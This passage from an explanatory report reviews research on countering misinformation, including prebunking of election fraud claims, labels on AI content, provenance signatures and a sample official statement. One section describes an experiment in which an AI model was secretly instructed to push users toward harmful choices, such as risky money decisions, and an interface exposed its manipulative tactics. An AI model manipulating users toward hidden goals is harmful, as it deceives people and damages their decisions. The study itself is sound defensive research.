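Fact-checks can also mislead. In the Dutch experiment by Hameleers and Marquart, invented fact-checks made a genuine speech less credible, and the effect was still present three days later. Readers evidently give some weight to the fact-check format itself. Fact-checkers should therefore explain how they reached their verdict, ideally with the original file or a second recording that others can examine.

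### Inoculation and its critics

Psychological inoculation is meant to prepare people for false claims before they meet them. It warns them that someone may mislead them, then shows them a weakened example with a rebuttal, much as a vaccine uses a weakened virus. Some versions are short texts, and others are games such as *Bad News*, in which players play someone who spreads disinformation and learn the usual tricks.

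*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) tested a text version on 4,293 registered American voters. Messages written by a language model reduced belief in false election rumours for at least a week and raised confidence in election integrity across party lines. Messages that a person had reviewed first did no better. Election offices could therefore answer new rumours quickly with such messages, but they'd have to consider how voters worried about AI manipulation would feel on learning that an AI wrote them.

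In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (2023), Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used signal detection methods to reanalyse earlier experiments on inoculation games. They concluded that the games made players more likely to call any item false, as the warning did in the first example, but no better at telling true news from false.

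Later evidence suggests that this criticism doesn't apply to inoculation in general. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (2025), Almog Simchon and colleagues pooled 33 experiments and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall. Individual games or texts can still fail, so it is worth running an inexpensive test on true items before using one.

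### Teaching people what to trust

Advice about the news usually consists of warning signs. In *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust in traditional media* (2024), Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Emma Hoes also tested tips for recognising reliable news. They randomly gave 3,919 Americans these tips, tips for spotting false news, a mixture of the two, or no tips.

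All three sets of tips improved discernment. The tips about reliable news raised acceptance of true stories, the sceptical tips lowered acceptance of false stories, and the mixture did both. The differences between the sets were small, but the tips about reliable news increased trust in traditional media the most, so they are the best choice where most of what people read is true. The same tips could do harm in a country whose main broadcasters lie for the government.

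Another approach is to correct people's estimates of how common bad behaviour is. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025), Angela Lee and colleagues found that Americans thought 47 percent of Facebook users had shared false news. The true figure is below 10 percent. Correcting such overestimates made people feel less negative and less inclined to think the country was in moral decline.

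In the Bayesian model, this correction could have a large effect. If a viewer lowers her estimate of the rate of fakes from 0.25 to a true rate of 0.005, her belief in the bribe rises from 33 to 96 percent. But Lee and colleagues corrected estimates of how many *people* post harmful material, not how likely a given video is to be fake, and they measured feelings about society instead of belief in recordings. And the reassuring infographic that Mortenson and colleagues tested barely changed what people believed about misinformation and left them less satisfied with democracy. Correcting people's estimates may help only if they trust the source of the numbers.

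### Explaining how elections are protected

The strongest evidence for any official message comes from three experiments in the United States and Brazil, reported in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025). The experiments compared two ways of countering false claims of election fraud. One explained the safeguards in advance, such as the testing of voting machines and the protection of drop boxes. The other quoted allies of the losing candidate who accepted the result. A comparison group read about unrelated topics such as sauces and hiking.

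The first experiment surveyed 3,772 Americans before the 2022 midterms, and the second surveyed 2,949 Brazilians in February 2023, four months after Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidency.

| Share of participants | Unrelated articles | Safeguards explained | Allies accept the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Biden was the rightful winner | 71.8% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| US Republicans: Biden was the rightful winner | 32.5% | 38.5% | 43.8% |
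| Brazil: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Brazil: believed false statements about elections | 29.4% | 23.6% | 27.3% |

In Brazil, Carey and colleagues asked people about true statements as well as false ones. Explaining the safeguards raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones. Quoting Bolsonaro's allies also raised belief in true statements but didn't significantly reduce belief in false ones. However, the questions stuck closely to the articles people had just read, so they partly tested memory and are weaker evidence that someone could judge a new rumour.

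These messages helped the people who most needed them. Among Brazilians with the warmest feelings towards Bolsonaro, either message raised confidence in the 2022 election from 20 percent to about 28 percent. Many other participants had already given the most confident answer available, so their scores could not rise.

The safeguards articles in both experiments began by warning that politically motivated groups were using misleading tactics "to confuse voters and sow distrust", so the articles themselves raised a small alarm about manipulation. In January 2023, Carey and colleagues tested whether this forewarning was necessary by giving some of 2,030 Americans the articles with it and others the same articles without it.

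Both versions raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones. The share who believed the false statements was 19.5 percent in the comparison group, 12.3 percent in the group that got the version with the forewarning, and 10.6 percent in the group that got the version without it. Among Republicans, the shares were 41.3, 24.4 and 19.7 percent, respectively. The version without the forewarning also had a significant effect on five of six broader measures of confidence and suspected fraud, while the version with it had no significant effect on any of them.

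Carey and colleagues conclude that the facts, rather than the forewarnings, made the messages effective. That seems right, but the versions with and without a forewarning differed significantly on only one of the six measures, so the case that forewarnings do harm is weaker than the case that they add nothing. Overall confidence also changed very little, with about 87 percent of every group confident in the 2022 election.

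How long the benefit lasts is less certain. After the first experiment, some effects of the safeguards articles on suspected fraud were still detectable in December, but most effects of quoting Republicans were not. However, the later estimates weren't measurably different from the original ones for either message, so the loss of detectable effects may be due as much to a smaller sample as to people forgetting the messages.

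Participants also had to read each article and answer a question about it. Voters outside a survey can scroll past the articles, which may be why the real campaign in Texas during the 2024 election didn't raise general confidence.

Facts about ballots are also of limited help to someone who fears AI persuasion. A voter who thinks chatbots have changed her neighbours' minds can't find out whether they have by reading about a drop box. She may learn that officials counted the votes correctly, whatever influenced her neighbours' choices. That is still worth telling her, because doubt about the count threatens an election more directly than fear of AI persuasion does.

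### Labels on AI content

Labels seem to be a neat solution because they warn people about particular items instead of everything. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Only some of the posts carried a label.

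Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The size of the effect depended somewhat on the wording. In the first experiment, a label that only identified the image as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14, and one that described it as manipulated lowered it by 0.27. In the second, belief fell most, by 0.34, with a label that identified the image as AI-generated and also warned that it could mislead people.

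Every image in these experiments was misleading, so the results don't show how a label affects belief in a true story illustrated with AI. Earlier research that Wittenberg and colleagues cite found that an AI label on a headline made people think the story was less accurate, whether it was true or false, because they assumed that AI had made up the whole story.

Labels on political arguments seem to do very little to reduce their persuasive effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labeling the messages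 as written by AI rather than a human expert made no difference to how persuasive they were, even though most participants believed the label.

These findings are easier to reconcile given what readers rely on in each case. An image is evidence only if a camera recorded the scene, and a headline only if somebody checked the facts, so learning that AI made either one matters a great deal. But a reader can judge an argument about student athletes without knowing who wrote it. Labels may therefore help with fake evidence, but they probably won't protect people from being persuaded by a chatbot that is openly identified as AI.

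### Genuine files without a provenance record

A provenance record shows where an item came from instead of marking it as suspect, which avoids some of these problems. But *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that a valid record can document how someone made a file, not whether the event in it happened. If two actors stage a bribe in front of a camera that signs its recordings, the video will still have a valid record.

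The opposite mistake is to treat a missing record as a sign of forgery. In the earlier example based on Darapaneni and colleagues' model, signing nine in ten genuine recordings cut the chance that an unsigned one was genuine from 70 percent to 19 percent. Signing only half would cut it to 54 percent. Darapaneni and colleagues call this drop a price on not signing.

A broadcaster can digitally sign everything it publishes, so that people don't doubt its genuine material for lacking a signature. Signing isn't an option for a bystander whose phone is too old to support it, or for a clerk who removes the data showing where a file came from so that her employer can't trace it.

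These percentages are calculations of what viewers should infer, but real viewers may not notice that a record is missing. If they do, it might help to tell them that many genuine files have no record. A fair test would show people signed and unsigned recordings of real events, with and without that explanation, and include some signed recordings of staged scenes.

### Exposing a chatbot's tactics during the conversation

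Warnings about chatbots can be specific too. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that exposes an assistant's manipulative tactics as it uses them. They recruited 488 Americans, who chose a topic and asked an AI assistant for advice. The assistant always had secret instructions to push them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions if they asked about managing money.

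The conversation looked ordinary to 250 participants. The other 238 saw a notice after the assistant's third reply, warning that the assistant could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply, and these participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a statement was. Those without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the belief the assistant was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those with it. Participants with the interface also trusted the assistant less. Their agreement that it had good intentions averaged 3.51 out of 7, versus 5.02 in the other group, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations.

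This loss of trust was justified, because the assistant was trying to manipulate participants. Yet they showed no resistance in about 40 percent of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5 percent. They more often argued with its advice or asked for something more specific.

Trust in AI assistants in general also fell, whether or not participants had used the interface. Belief that AI assistants have users' interests at heart fell more among those who had used it (d = −0.32), but the other declines didn't differ measurably between the groups.

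Smith and colleagues asked the second set of general questions only after telling everyone that the assistant had been manipulative. By then the comparison group had also received a disclosure, just a later one, so this result doesn't prove that exposing manipulation does no extra damage to general trust. The fall in both groups does suggest that finding out about one manipulative chatbot makes people warier of others. Some of that wariness may be reasonable, since they had just learned how easily an assistant can hide its aims.

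The experiment also used only a manipulative assistant, so it can't show whether the interface would make people reject good advice from an honest one. The tags were unusually accurate because the interface had access to the assistant's plan for each reply.

An interface for ordinary chatbots would have to infer manipulation from the text, which is much harder. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. False alarms would again be a problem. If 1 percent of assistants are manipulative, and a detector flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the honest ones, 11 of every 12 assistants it flags will be honest. At that error rate, a tool meant to protect people could lead them to distrust good advice.

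### What an official could say

An experiment in Australia and Canada, described by Sanhueza in *AI, Misinformation, and Electoral Integrity*, tests whether officials can acknowledge AI threats without reducing trust. *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy* (Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca, 2025) sets out the planned design of what looks like the Australian part. The fieldwork, with about 3,500 people, ended on 19 December 2025, according to the registry entry by Biddle and colleagues. No results from the experiment seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

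Participants imagine that an electoral commission, a group of independent fact-checkers or a social media platform has investigated AI content after an election in an unnamed country. The false AI content it finds is widespread, moderate or minimal, and almost no voters, some voters or most voters could identify it. Participants then rate their trust in the findings and the election, among other things.

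The part about voters' abilities is the most interesting because it could show whether people trust an election more when told that their fellow voters weren't easily fooled. But every participant reads about an investigation, so the study can't show whether making an announcement works better than making none.

Until results arrive, officials have to borrow from research on other subjects. Suppose an electoral commission finds, two weeks before a vote, that someone has been running fake accounts with AI-written posts. It could publish this statement, if every sentence were true:

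1. "Since 1 October, 140 accounts with invented names have posted AI-written messages about this election, and we have listed them on our website." Naming the accounts lets readers discount those posts without doubting others. The general warning about deepfakes that Ternovski and colleagues tested made people suspicious of genuine videos.
2. "About 6,000 of our 3 million voters saw the posts, and we don't know whether anyone voted differently because of them." This follows the balanced article, which stated the limits of the threat as well as the danger and did no measurable harm.
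3. "The accounts had no access to the count, which uses paper ballots that officials from both main parties check against the machine totals." In the experiments by Carey and colleagues, facts about safeguards raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones.
4. "Observers from both parties have examined our evidence and agree with these findings." Bordia and colleagues found that denials work better from a source people consider honest, and different voters will consider different observers honest.
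5. "Our own videos carry a digital signature, but a video without one may still be genuine." The second half is there to protect the bystander with the old phone.
6. "We don't yet know who ran the accounts, and we will publish what we learn, including any corrections, on 20 October." A date gives people some reason to wait, and the rumour formula predicts less gossip once the facts are clearer.

The statement leaves out any general line about sinister groups trying to confuse voters, since the forewarning added nothing in the American test.

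Nobody has tested these six sentences together, or on a suspected AI campaign. The second is the riskiest, given what happened with the reassuring infographic. The fifth is based on a calculation, and the sixth promises an update using a formula that few researchers have tested directly. People who think the commission is part of the plot may reject all six.

In a proper trial, researchers would randomly assign voters to receive this statement, an alarmist version or nothing. Two weeks later, they would ask the voters about true and false claims and show them real and fake videos. The group that receives nothing is essential because only 6,000 people saw the original posts, and a statement on the evening news would tell hundreds of thousands more that somebody had tried to manipulate them.
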